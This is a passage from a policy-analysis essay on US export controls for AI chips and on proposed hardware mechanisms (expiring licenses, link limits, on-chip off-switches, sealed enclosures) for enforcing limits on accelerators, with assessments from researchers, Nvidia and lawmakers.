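The US government changed the rule more than a year before V3 came out, so DeepSeek's success can't have been the reason. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that chips below the original thresholds could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that link speed would no longer count. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this parameter. The change also removed the wording about programming that applied to the link-speed threshold.

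The arithmetic score remained, under the new name of total processing performance. The A800 reaches 624 trillion operations per second on sparse 16-bit data, and half of that, 312 trillion, on dense data:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The result is above 4,800 whatever the speed of the links. The A800 had the same score in 2022, when only its slower links kept it outside the rule. The H800 exceeds the threshold by much more. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion sparse operations for the H100 SXM, or about 989 trillion dense ones, and if the H800 kept that speed, it scores about 15,800.

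The agency also added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. It is there to stop buyers from getting around the limit with a larger number of smaller chips. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimeters, so an A800 made from the same chip has a density of about 6.04. For data-center chips, the thresholds were these:

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Requirement for export to China |
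|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to the government |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to the government |

After receiving a notice, the government had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead or needed a license after all.

If a maker split the A800's design into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, well below 4,800, but would still need a license because its density would remain 6.04. Four equal chips would score 1,248 each and would not need a license, but the buyer would have to connect four chips in place of each A800.

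Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800. It does capture the A800, but the calculation above shows that the chip's arithmetic performance alone was enough to capture it once the rules stopped counting link speed.

To sell a chip of the A800's size without a license or a notice, a maker now had to bring its score below 2,400, less than half of the A800's. This ceiling is also fixed, but it is harder to get around with software. Software can hide slow communication by scheduling it to run during computation, but no similar technique makes up for missing computing power. The buyer needs more chips, more time or a method that uses less arithmetic.

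The rule made an exception for chips below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centers. This protects sales of gaming cards, but it depends on the maker's intentions rather than on anything fixed in the chip. Buyers can ignore those intentions, as Chinese workshops have done by moving gaming GPUs onto server boards.

### Later policy on fixed ceilings

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368 under the new formula, just below 2,400. Its links run at the H100's full 900 GB/s because the rule no longer gave Nvidia a reason to slow them.

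In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government required a license for the H20 as well, and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. This brought back link speed as a criterion eighteen months after the agency dropped it. US policy on selling such chips to China has shifted more than once since then. A chip takes years to design, and its fuses can't be changed to match a threshold that moves every year or so. The A800s that Nvidia's customers had already bought stayed limited to 400 GB/s after that limit no longer affected whether the chip needed a license.

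More recent controls also depend on who uses a chip. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarizes a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there, even if the data center is outside China. The rule also extends license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on.

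Fixed numbers still help determine which chips these rules cover. But a chip in a Malaysian data center has the same fuses whether a Chinese or a Malaysian customer rents it.

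## Engineering designs for enforceable limits on AI chips

In January 2024 the research institute RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper that proposed two limits an AI chip could carry after export. One is a license that expires, after which the chip runs very slowly. The other allows fast links only within an approved set of chips. Unlike the A800's cap, a license could treat Malaysian and Chinese customers differently. Engineers have since worked out in some detail how to build such limits, though almost all of this work is still on paper.

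### Licenses that run out

A license here is a small digital file that the chip reads, separate from the export licenses that governments issue. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts that RAND's scheme needs. Gabriel Kulp worked on both papers. The license permits a certain amount of work, a meter on the chip counts the work, and a throttle slows the chip when the count reaches that amount.

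In RAND's version, an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. A smuggler with 10,000 unlicensed accelerators would then have about as much computing power as 100 licensed ones. On 100 H800s, DeepSeek's V3 would have taken more than three years to train instead of 57 days.

The meter could count clock cycles, arithmetic operations, memory traffic or energy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a budget of arithmetic operations, set by a national regulator or a treaty body, so that no one could finish a large training run without new permission. GPUs already have counters for most of these quantities, but users can reset them because they are meant for finding slow code. A license meter would need counters that users can't change.

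RAND compares its proposed licenses with Intel On Demand, which sells customers licenses to unlock features already present in a processor. Intel's program shows that a chipmaker can sell hardware with some functions turned off and turn them on later. It is much weaker evidence that such locks would withstand attackers, because Intel's customers can buy the features they would gain by cheating, while a company that unlocked smuggled accelerators would gain computing power it could not legally buy.

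*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes putting the license check in a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center chip. The module would block the chip if its license had expired or its firmware was out of date. Unlike rollback protection, the firmware check would force owners to install new firmware. CNAS found that current AI chips had some of the necessary parts, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to add adequate protection.

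In all these schemes, the chip's identity and the key for checking licenses have to stay fixed, but the authority can use each new license to change how much work it permits. The schemes assume that the owner can't tamper with the meter or the throttle.

### Approved sets of chips

RAND calls its limit on links between chips a "fixed set". Each accelerator belongs to a group, or pod, and exchanges data at full speed only with the other chips in that pod. Traffic to any chip outside it is very slow. Ansari describes a proposal of this kind with a ceiling of 1 GB/s.

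A fixed membership list is a problem when a chip breaks, which happens regularly in a large cluster. The operator then has to add a new chip to the pod, which is also what an attacker would want to do. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether the list can be updated securely and how large a pod should be.

They also describe a more flexible version, in which each chip has a fixed cryptographic identity, verifies the identity of every chip it connects to, and enforces a maximum number of partners. A regulator could raise or lower the maximum with an authorized message.

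Some component has to identify which chips are connected, which is hard because an accelerator or network switch can detect only its immediate neighbors. One solution is for each chip to encrypt everything it sends. Whoever distributes the decryption keys then controls the size of the cluster, because a chip added without a key can't read the data.

The main weakness is that an attacker may not have to unlock every chip. Pods could train one model together using a method like DiLoCo, which needs only occasional exchanges between them. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could carry those exchanges, which might make the attack much cheaper than an attack on licenses, which requires unlocking every chip. Data could also take a slower route through the host computers. The researchers expect better decentralized training methods to weaken limits on links much more than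 they weaken licenses.

### A license check in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out the simplest license check that existing chips might be able to run after a firmware update. The regulator signs each license, which specifies the number of clock cycles allowed, the ID of one chip and a license number. The paper's example allows 10^15 cycles, or a little under six days at two billion cycles per second, roughly an H100's top speed.

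After secure boot, the process goes like this:

1. The firmware looks for a stored license that names this chip, has a higher number than any license the chip has used before, allows a sensible amount of work and carries the regulator's signature.
2. If it finds none, the chip reports an error and does no computing until somebody supplies one.
3. If it finds one, it records the license number and adds the permitted cycles to an allowance.
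4. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts, and the firmware goes back to step 1.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip has been in use. The firmware doesn't need to recognize what the chip is computing, so Petrie thinks the change is probably simpler than Nvidia's cap on Ethereum mining.

With licenses of this size, a training run like V3's would need about ten per chip. A regulator that stopped issuing them could halt the run within six days, unless the company had saved some up. Petrie suggests that regulators require attestation that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing more. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a protected clock on the chip, so that licenses can expire.

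This design depends entirely on signed firmware, because the license check, the allowance and the regulator's public key are all in the firmware. An owner who could install altered firmware could remove the check, or replace the regulator's key with their own and issue themselves licenses.

It also needs rollback protection, because the maker's older signed firmware has no license check. Petrie proposes that owners raise the chip's minimum firmware version when they install the new firmware, and that the chip attest that they did so.

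Rollback protection helps less when someone finds a flaw in a release that includes the check. The maker can fix the flaw and raise the minimum version again, but a chip whose owner never installs the fix can keep running the flawed release. Withholding licenses does not pressure that owner to update if the flaw lets the chip run without them.

The chipmaker also keeps more power than the regulator. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each license, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, so that someone who steals one regulator's key can't issue licenses. But anyone with the maker's firmware key could sign firmware that has no license check.

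Chips already in use raise a practical problem because their owners would have to install an update that restricts their own hardware. Petrie's suggestions include requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips.

### What a fuse can count

The chip has to keep a record of which licenses it has used, or the owner could reuse the same one indefinitely. Ordinary flash memory isn't good enough, because an owner who can rewrite it could restore an earlier copy of the record. Signing the record wouldn't prevent this, since the earlier copy also has a valid signature.

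Petrie prefers to record used licenses in spare fuses, which can't be reset once blown. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of these. If each license uses one fuse, 300 fuses would last nearly five years with the six-day licenses above, and 50 would last less than ten months. Larger licenses would make the fuses last longer, but each would also let a stolen chip run for longer.

In Petrie's basic design, the unused part of a license is lost when the chip loses power, so each restart requires a new license and uses another fuse. A chip with 50 spare fuses could start up only 50 times, however large the licenses were.

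The license check needs to store several things, and fuses suit only some of them:

| What the chip stores | How often it changes | Could fuses hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's public key | Never, if the design fixes it | Yes |
| The chip's own ID | Never | Yes |
| The number of the last license | Once per license | Yes, until the fuses run out |
| The work left on this license | Constantly | No |

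A license's remaining allowance changes billions of times a second, and a strap can't even keep count of used licenses. A strap or a fuse could set a fixed limit on a chip's links, but neither could manage a license by itself.

If the chip has no protected memory to spare, Petrie proposes a fallback that needs no record of old licenses. At start-up the chip generates a request containing fresh random data, the owner forwards it to the regulator, and the regulator signs it if the chip is authorized. The firmware checks the signature and enables a set amount of computing. An old license doesn't work because it was issued for an earlier request. The drawback is that the owner has to contact the regulator at every start-up.

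Petrie did not build a prototype, but estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. Petrie cites Nvidia's public documents as evidence that the H100 has the necessary security features. Petrie also acknowledges that the design is vulnerable to physical attacks, and hopes they would be too expensive or unreliable to use on thousands of chips. The cheap voltage attacks on the RP2350 are a reason for caution, at least until somebody tests the same idea on an accelerator.

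### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

An attacker who defeats the firmware check unlocks the whole chip. Petrie's later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tries to prevent this with thousands of security blocks that each check licenses independently.

Each block controls a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right, so stopping enough blocks would make the chip's results useless. A block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Before the block will work, an authority has to sign a random number that the block has just generated.

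The blocks would take up very little of the chip. Most of each block is a circuit for checking signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each. With the rest of the block, the paper rounds this up to 40,000 transistors:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would add 0.5% to its transistor count. Using that percentage for area assumes the blocks are as dense as the rest of the chip, and it leaves out the wiring that carries requests and licenses around the chip. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the blocks would be a small part of a large accelerator.

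Issuing the licenses might be harder. A million such chips, with two licenses per block per day, would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second, which is a heavy load for the guarded machines that would hold the private key. Over five years the authority would issue about 36 trillion licenses. The random numbers are 128 bits long, so the chance that a new one matches any used in those licenses is about 1 in 10^25.

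An attacker who edits the chip physically would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. If a laboratory could edit a block safely 999 times out of 1,000, an invented and generous figure, it would still ruin about ten blocks in a chip with 10,000. The chip might remain usable, since makers routinely sell large chips with some cores disabled, but the laboratory would have to make thousands of precise edits on every chip. The paper adds that the smallest features on modern accelerators are too fine for most common editing tools to resolve.

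The design is less convincing against a weakness that every block shares. If an attacker stole the private key or found a flaw in the signature check, 10,000 blocks would offer no more protection than one. The public key is part of the chip's layout, so no update could replace it on chips already sold. The paper suggests using different keys for different batches, which would limit the damage, but the maker would have to change the layout for each batch. Losing the private key would be just as bad, because all the chips would stop working permanently if the authority lost every copy.

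A chip could mix several types of block to avoid depending on one kind of check. One alternative type uses an antifuse counter instead of random numbers. Daily licenses for five years would need about 2,000 antifuse bits per block, or 20 million if all 10,000 blocks were of this type, compared with 4,096 fuse bits in the whole ESP32-S3.

Another design uses no cryptography. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each license must contain 50 of them, which the block selects at random. After 100 monthly licenses, an owner who kept copies would know at most half of the bits, and so about 25 of the next 50. Guessing the rest could take 2^25 (about 34 million) attempts, which would take about a year because the block accepts only one per second. But this design puts a secret back on the chip, in the kind of memory that IOActive has shown how to read. Each block would need its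 own secret, so that reading one didn't unlock the others.

In the main design, the blocks and the public key are permanent, and only the licenses can change. The authority can decide which chips run and for how long, but it can't add a rule about what they compute. The paper gives a circuit-level plan and cost estimates but doesn't report a manufactured chip. The blocks can't be added to existing accelerators, so protection would have to start with a new chip design.

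### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

An off-switch is not enough to enforce some rules. For example, two countries might agree that neither will train a model with more than a certain number of operations, and might want to revise that number later. *flex HEGs memo* (2024), where "flex HEGs" stands for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", set out the requirements for a device that could enforce such agreements. Even highly sophisticated tampering should not bypass the device's check without permanently ruining the accelerator, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without new hardware.

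*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into an open-source, auditable design meant to withstand tampering even by states. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the most detailed engineering account. In its design, a second, smaller processor monitors the accelerator and checks its activity against the rules, and a secure enclosure surrounds both.

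The second processor, called the guarantee processor, might read the accelerator's memory, its network traffic or its power use. It could then sign a certificate that a training run stayed within an agreed limit, without revealing the model or the data. It could also block work that breaks a rule. To recheck a sample of the accelerator's calculations, it would need about as much computing power as one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip.

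The rules are software, and the processor accepts a new version only if enough of the parties named in advance have approved it. An update could also change who must approve later updates. The hardware, the processor's secret identity and the enclosure stay fixed. The scheme is therefore far more adaptable than a fuse, but it relies on a general-purpose computer to enforce the limits, and that computer's updatable software can have bugs. Petrie and Aarne's design also needs a trustworthy clock, a good source of random numbers and some assurance that the manufacturer hasn't hidden a back door in the processor. They suggest buying processors from three manufacturers and acting on a majority vote.

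How strong the enclosure must be depends on what a country has promised. If the country only has to show what its chips did in the past, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough, because inspectors would discover the tampering. A promise about future use requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, because the country could openly break a tamper-evident one and keep computing.

Such an enclosure might have a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, which causes a sensor to trigger the response. This could be a damaging voltage, thousands of antifuses that permanently scramble the chip, or a thin layer of material that burns hot enough to destroy it. The sensors need a battery, since an attacker could otherwise open the enclosure while the power was off.

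A design can also avoid the battery by deriving a secret key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes them, which destroys the key. If the accelerator's firmware were encrypted with that key, the chip could no longer start. But an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from a disloyal employee, might be able to get every disabled chip working again.

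Destroying an accelerator because of a false alarm would be expensive. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every 100 years, a data center with 100,000 separately enclosed accelerators would lose about 1,000 of them a year.

### Heat and data links

Sealed enclosures already protect the small security processors that banks and others use for cryptography, but those processors produce far less heat than an AI accelerator. Nvidia's B200 can give off 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and all of that heat has to leave the enclosure.

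The enclosure wall can run between the chip and its cooler, but it must then be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. Alternatively, the cooler can go inside the enclosure. With fans, this means letting air through the wall, perhaps through a metal foam that blocks any straight path for a tool. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

Petrie and Aarne also consider enclosing a whole tray or rack of accelerators, which is easier to fit around standard equipment. But when an accelerator fails, either somebody has to open the enclosure or the operator has to have included spares and leave the broken one inside. A larger enclosure also gives an attacker a larger surface to attack, and each successful breach exposes more accelerators.

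The guarantee processor can't easily determine what a cluster is doing by monitoring one chip, because each chip seems to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an "interlock", a component that all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through. The designers can then build the system without knowing how the accelerator works internally or trusting its maker's description of it.

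The interlock has to keep up with the traffic, and it should encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating each byte takes about 75 operations. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second, so they can compare the work of encryption with the chip's total capacity:

| Traffic | Speed | Share of an H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|
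| Connection to the host | 128 GB/s | About 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | About 3% |
| The chip's own working memory | 3,000 GB/s | About 11% |

Dedicated circuits might improve on these rough figures. The overhead of encrypting the links looks manageable, but the closer the interlock is to the chip's memory, the more overhead it adds and the more it could slow the accelerator.

The easiest place to add an interlock to existing machines is the network card, which operators can already replace. A fast network card handles about 100 GB/s, but it doesn't carry the NVLink traffic within a server or rack, so an interlock there would miss most of the data that closely linked GPUs exchange. The interlock might be able to fill this gap by reading the accelerator's memory directly, but Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which protects customers' privacy, currently blocks outside devices from doing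 so. Privacy protection also interferes with monitoring through the performance counters.

### What engineers have built

The existing prototype of a flexible guarantee measures an accelerator's power use in detail. These measurements could help verify what a chip is doing, but they don't restrict what it does, and the prototype doesn't test whether an enclosure would survive an attack. Another research group has built an enclosure that detects intrusion with radio waves, but when Petrie and Aarne wrote, the group had tested the detection only with metal probes.

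The best evidence for the enclosure comes from the cryptographic processors. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US government's standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though someone had broken an older IBM model. The engineers still conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. This is a serious gap because the aim in 2024 was to withstand states.

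O'Gara and colleagues define "tamper-proof" as secure against the abilities and budget of any relevant attacker. By that definition, an enclosure that a state can open might be tamper-proof against a smuggler but is only tamper-resistant under a treaty between rival powers.

These papers show that the designs are feasible if their assumptions hold, such as a sound signature check, an honest manufacturer and a meter that nobody can fool. They don't show how well the designs would resist attack in use. Testing that requires a physical device and people trying to break it. Raspberry Pi also had a sensible design and published documents, but outsiders found five ways around it.

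Rohlf (2024), a security engineer who reviewed the RAND and CNAS proposals, argues that the cost of an attack must grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. A programming error in the license check would be as bad as a shared secret key, because an attacker could write one exploit and use it on every chip. Rohlf expects a state to look much harder for such an error than people have looked for ways to unlock iPhones, because the state would gain far more. That seems right, and it applies most to the flexible designs because they contain the most software.

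### Short hardware lifetimes

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a successful attack might do only limited harm because AI accelerators are in use for a short time. They last about three years, or customers replace them after about two when a better generation comes out. If the maker fixes each known flaw in the next generation, attackers have to start again. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest giving different chips different designs, so that one attack works on only some of them.

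This depends on the maker finding out what went wrong. NiceHash kept its method for unlocking Nvidia's mining cap secret, and a state would have even stronger reasons to keep such a method secret. The replacement cycle also helps least with chips sold just before the fix, which would remain vulnerable for their whole working lives. A buyer cut off from newer chips by export controls would probably keep the old ones running for longer than three years.

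Even a fairly short period of unlocked use could matter. If attackers needed 18 months to unlock a chip that lasts three years, they would have 18 months left to use it, enough for nine consecutive training runs like V3's.

The same cycle determines how soon any of these designs could take effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding their hardware to all the leading accelerators would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older generation stops being useful for frontier AI. If makers had started in April 2025, when the report came out, the protected chips would have replaced the unprotected ones between the start of 2029 and 2033. Until then, as Rohlf points out, an adversary could use chips without the mechanism.

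## What assessors, chipmakers and governments say

Nobody has built most of these designs and let outsiders attack them, so judging them involves a good deal of guesswork. Researchers, chipmakers, lawmakers and foreign governments have judged them anyway, and most have something to gain or lose.

### Ansari's ratings

Ansari, an academic at the University of Chester, has less at stake than a chipmaker, though the April 2026 survey calls for more research funding, which academics often want. Ansari reviewed the policy literature since 2022 and engineering work on hardware security, merged overlapping proposals into twenty mechanisms, and rated each on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have at least a working prototype. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative"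 one has no clear path to being built. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

These ratings matter most for limiting a chip:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Export controls | Currently deployable |
| Limits on cluster size, outside the chip | Near-term |
| Locating chips with software | Near-term |
| Locating chips with tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
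| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches inside the chip | Requires R&D |
| Disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D, and politically speculative |
| Limits on links between chips, inside the chip | Speculative |

Ansari assigned the ratings without a panel of experts, and acknowledges that secret work at chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further along.

The bottom row is surprising, because Nvidia released a chip with slower links, the A800, in 2022. Ansari quotes Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, and two colleagues, who wrote that chips with inherent networking limits "do not exist today". They presumably meant limits strict enough to stop anyone from combining the chips into a large cluster, and the A800's 400 GB/s limit was not that strict. The rating also makes sense for limits based on approved sets of chips, but not for a fixed cap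 on link speed, which Nvidia has already sold.

Ansari compares three designs for metering. The cheapest would adapt the H100's existing performance counters, but firmware can reach them, so Ansari considers this design the weakest against a hostile owner. It might be good enough for a domestic regulator working with cooperative cloud companies. For agreements between countries, Ansari prefers a second processor in a sealed enclosure. Ansari writes that nobody has addressed how much this would reduce performance. That overlooks Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate that encrypting an H100's NVLink traffic would take work equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity.

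Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each of the thousands of off-switches in Petrie's design, once designers add circuits that detect faults and hide what the power consumption would reveal. Getting these defenses right would be harder than fitting them on the chip, which probably has room. If they tripled the size of every off-switch (an invented figure), 10,000 off-switches would need 1.2 billion transistors, or 1.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

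Heim argues that hardware mechanisms need a demonstrated benefit over software ones. This is hard to show for an off-switch because makers could add a license check to existing chips through firmware. To justify a new chip design, the off-switch has to survive attacks that defeat the firmware check, which nobody can demonstrate without a manufactured chip. Ansari reports that a 2024 paper Heim co-wrote called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven".

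The people who propose these controls mostly agree that they still lack adequate protection against attackers. RAND's 2024 working paper, which proposed expiring licenses, called for more research into keeping such mechanisms secure when an adversary has the chip. O'Gara and colleagues want protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

### Ranking attackers and finding evidence of tampering

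Ansari ranks attackers by their resources. A company trying to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly attack software, and secure boot can in principle stop that. A well-funded private group could also attack selected chips physically, for instance with fault injection. States could edit circuits or reverse-engineer the whole chip. Ansari thinks a state would be more dangerous if it interfered with design or manufacture, because it could put a back door in every chip of a production run.

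This ranking probably underestimates companies. Aedan Cullen made the RP2350 misread its fuses with less than $1,000 of equipment, and Chinese factories already move GPUs to new boards as a business. A company with 10,000 restricted accelerators could afford to hire people with both skills. A hardware attack might well fail, since an H100 is a harder target than the one-dollar RP2350, but a regulator shouldn't assume that the company would try only software attacks.

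Ansari argues that hardware can be useful without being tamper-proof. It has to make cheating cost more than complying for companies and private groups, and leave evidence that somebody can find later if a state cheats. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors countries' nuclear material through accounting, inspections and remote surveillance but cannot switch off a reactor remotely.

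Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a country has tampered with 100 of its 10,000 accelerators. If inspectors pick 300 at random and can always recognize tampering, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

In practice, inspectors may not always recognize tampering. Editing a chip's circuits leaves physical damage, but Marius Muench's voltage attack on the RP2350 didn't require altering the chip. An owner who used a similar attack could remove the equipment before the inspectors arrived, and the chip might look untouched.

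The IAEA also inspects only countries that have agreed to inspections. Smugglers haven't agreed to them, and inspectors can't examine a chip if they don't know where it is. Tamper evidence therefore works much better for a treaty than for export controls.

Ansari also worries that time will run out. Governments can demand changes to chips partly because so few companies make advanced ones, and Ansari estimates that this leverage could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. CNAS puts development time at 18 months to four years, and Ansari adds another four years for the mechanisms to become widespread. If work began in April 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. In the meantime, Ansari advises governments to fund the research rather than pass laws that assume the mechanisms already exist.

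### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia has an obvious interest in opposing any such control, because it would have to build the control and then persuade customers to buy chips that contained it. In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company writes that its chips do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them.

Nvidia calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It argues that a law requiring a kill switch would oblige companies to create a weakness, whereas governments and industry hurried to eliminate Spectre and Meltdown, two serious weaknesses in processors, when researchers found them. Nvidia sees a phone's remote-wipe feature as different because it is optional software that the owner controls.

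Nvidia also objects that a kill switch is a single point of failure. Good security uses several layers, so that one flaw can't bring down a whole system. Medical scanners and air-traffic radar use GPUs, and the company says that adding a way to disable them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip provided strong encryption, but the government kept a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and Nvidia says the mere existence of government access also undermined users' confidence.

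The Clipper chip is a slightly awkward precedent for Nvidia's argument. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while making the government's access useless. That flaw let users escape the control, which should worry anyone who hopes to restrain a chip's owner, but it didn't help hackers attack those users. Clipper also gave the government access to private messages, whereas a speed limit on an accelerator need not reveal any customer data.

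Nvidia's objections are strong against remote off-switches like Petrie's, which depend on a private key that the authority could lose or a thief could steal. A fixed ceiling needs no key. It is still permanent and beyond the user's control, but Nvidia was willing to sell the A800 and H800 with such ceilings.

Nvidia's secure boot already depends on a powerful key. Nvidia presumably accepts the risk that the key could be stolen because signed firmware protects customers more than it endangers them. A government could make a similar argument for a license key, but customers would be harder to convince because they benefit from secure boot and would gain little from a license.

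The post is mainly about controls that work "without user knowledge and consent". Publishing the details of a license scheme would address the complaint about knowledge but hardly the one about consent, because the scheme is meant to restrain owners who don't want to be restrained.

### China's questions about the H20

A few days before that post, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had a backdoor, and no evidence of one has become public.

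China is investing heavily in a domestic chip industry, which gave it its own reasons to discourage purchases of the H20. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* suspected that the Chinese government knew the American ideas for tracking and switching off chips were practically impossible and was mocking them. Even if the accusation was insincere, it shows how easily a US proposal can become an argument against buying American chips.

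Nvidia also issued a denial after a report claimed that US officials were adding trackers to shipments of AI chips. The company said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", according to the Windows Central article of that title. Both the report and the denial could be true, because an official can hide a tracker in a shipment without changing the chip.

Buyers who distrust a control may turn to chips that lack it. Ansari cites a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up innovation in the rival country. A remote off switch seems more likely to provoke distrust than a fixed performance limit. A customer can measure an accelerator's link speed, as DeepSeek did with its H800s, but can't easily prove that the chip has no hidden off switch.

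### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the main US bill in this area, would require much less than a kill switch. Eight House members from both parties introduced it in May 2025 after reports that smugglers were taking restricted chips into China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip. Rehman, who has no legal background, counts about four acceptable kinds of mechanism. The department would choose among them and could require just one, such as periodic audits at the approved site or a system in which chips respond to signals that test their location.

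Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a dishonest owner could move chips before the auditors came. The bill's deadlines are also longer than those in the 2025 version. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the main requirement might not take effect until December 2027.

The requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. This fits Ansari's advice not to mandate technology that doesn't exist yet. It also means the deadline alone wouldn't push chipmakers to develop anything stronger.

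The main requirement sets no ceiling on a chip's performance and no standard of tamper resistance. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that left throttling and telemetry (automatic reports from the chip) for a feasibility study and a later review. The draft excluded consumer hardware. It also prohibited features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, which addresses part of Nvidia's complaint about kill switches.

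As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) covers two versions of the defense bill, one from the full House and one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Chip Security Act is one of three chip-security bills that senators are considering for their version. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a slate of bills to restrict chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His support improves the chances that some chip measure will pass, but negotiators can still change the wording.

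### What Nvidia told a congressman

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Its members would have to pay for the tracking and might lose sales because of it.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", but "never put anything in writing". Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that the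 magazine considered Nvidia's reported remark an admission beyond anything the company had said publicly.

Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so this is an interested party's memory of a private conversation. But Foster is a former physicist who has designed chips, and is less likely than most politicians to have misunderstood the engineers. Foster told Reuters that much of the necessary technology is already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

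Nvidia's products also support Foster's position. heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling* relays a report that the company had developed software to show which country a chip is in, initially for its Blackwell generation. In December 2025, three months before the association called tracking "potentially infeasible", Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centers and could indicate which country a GPU is in.

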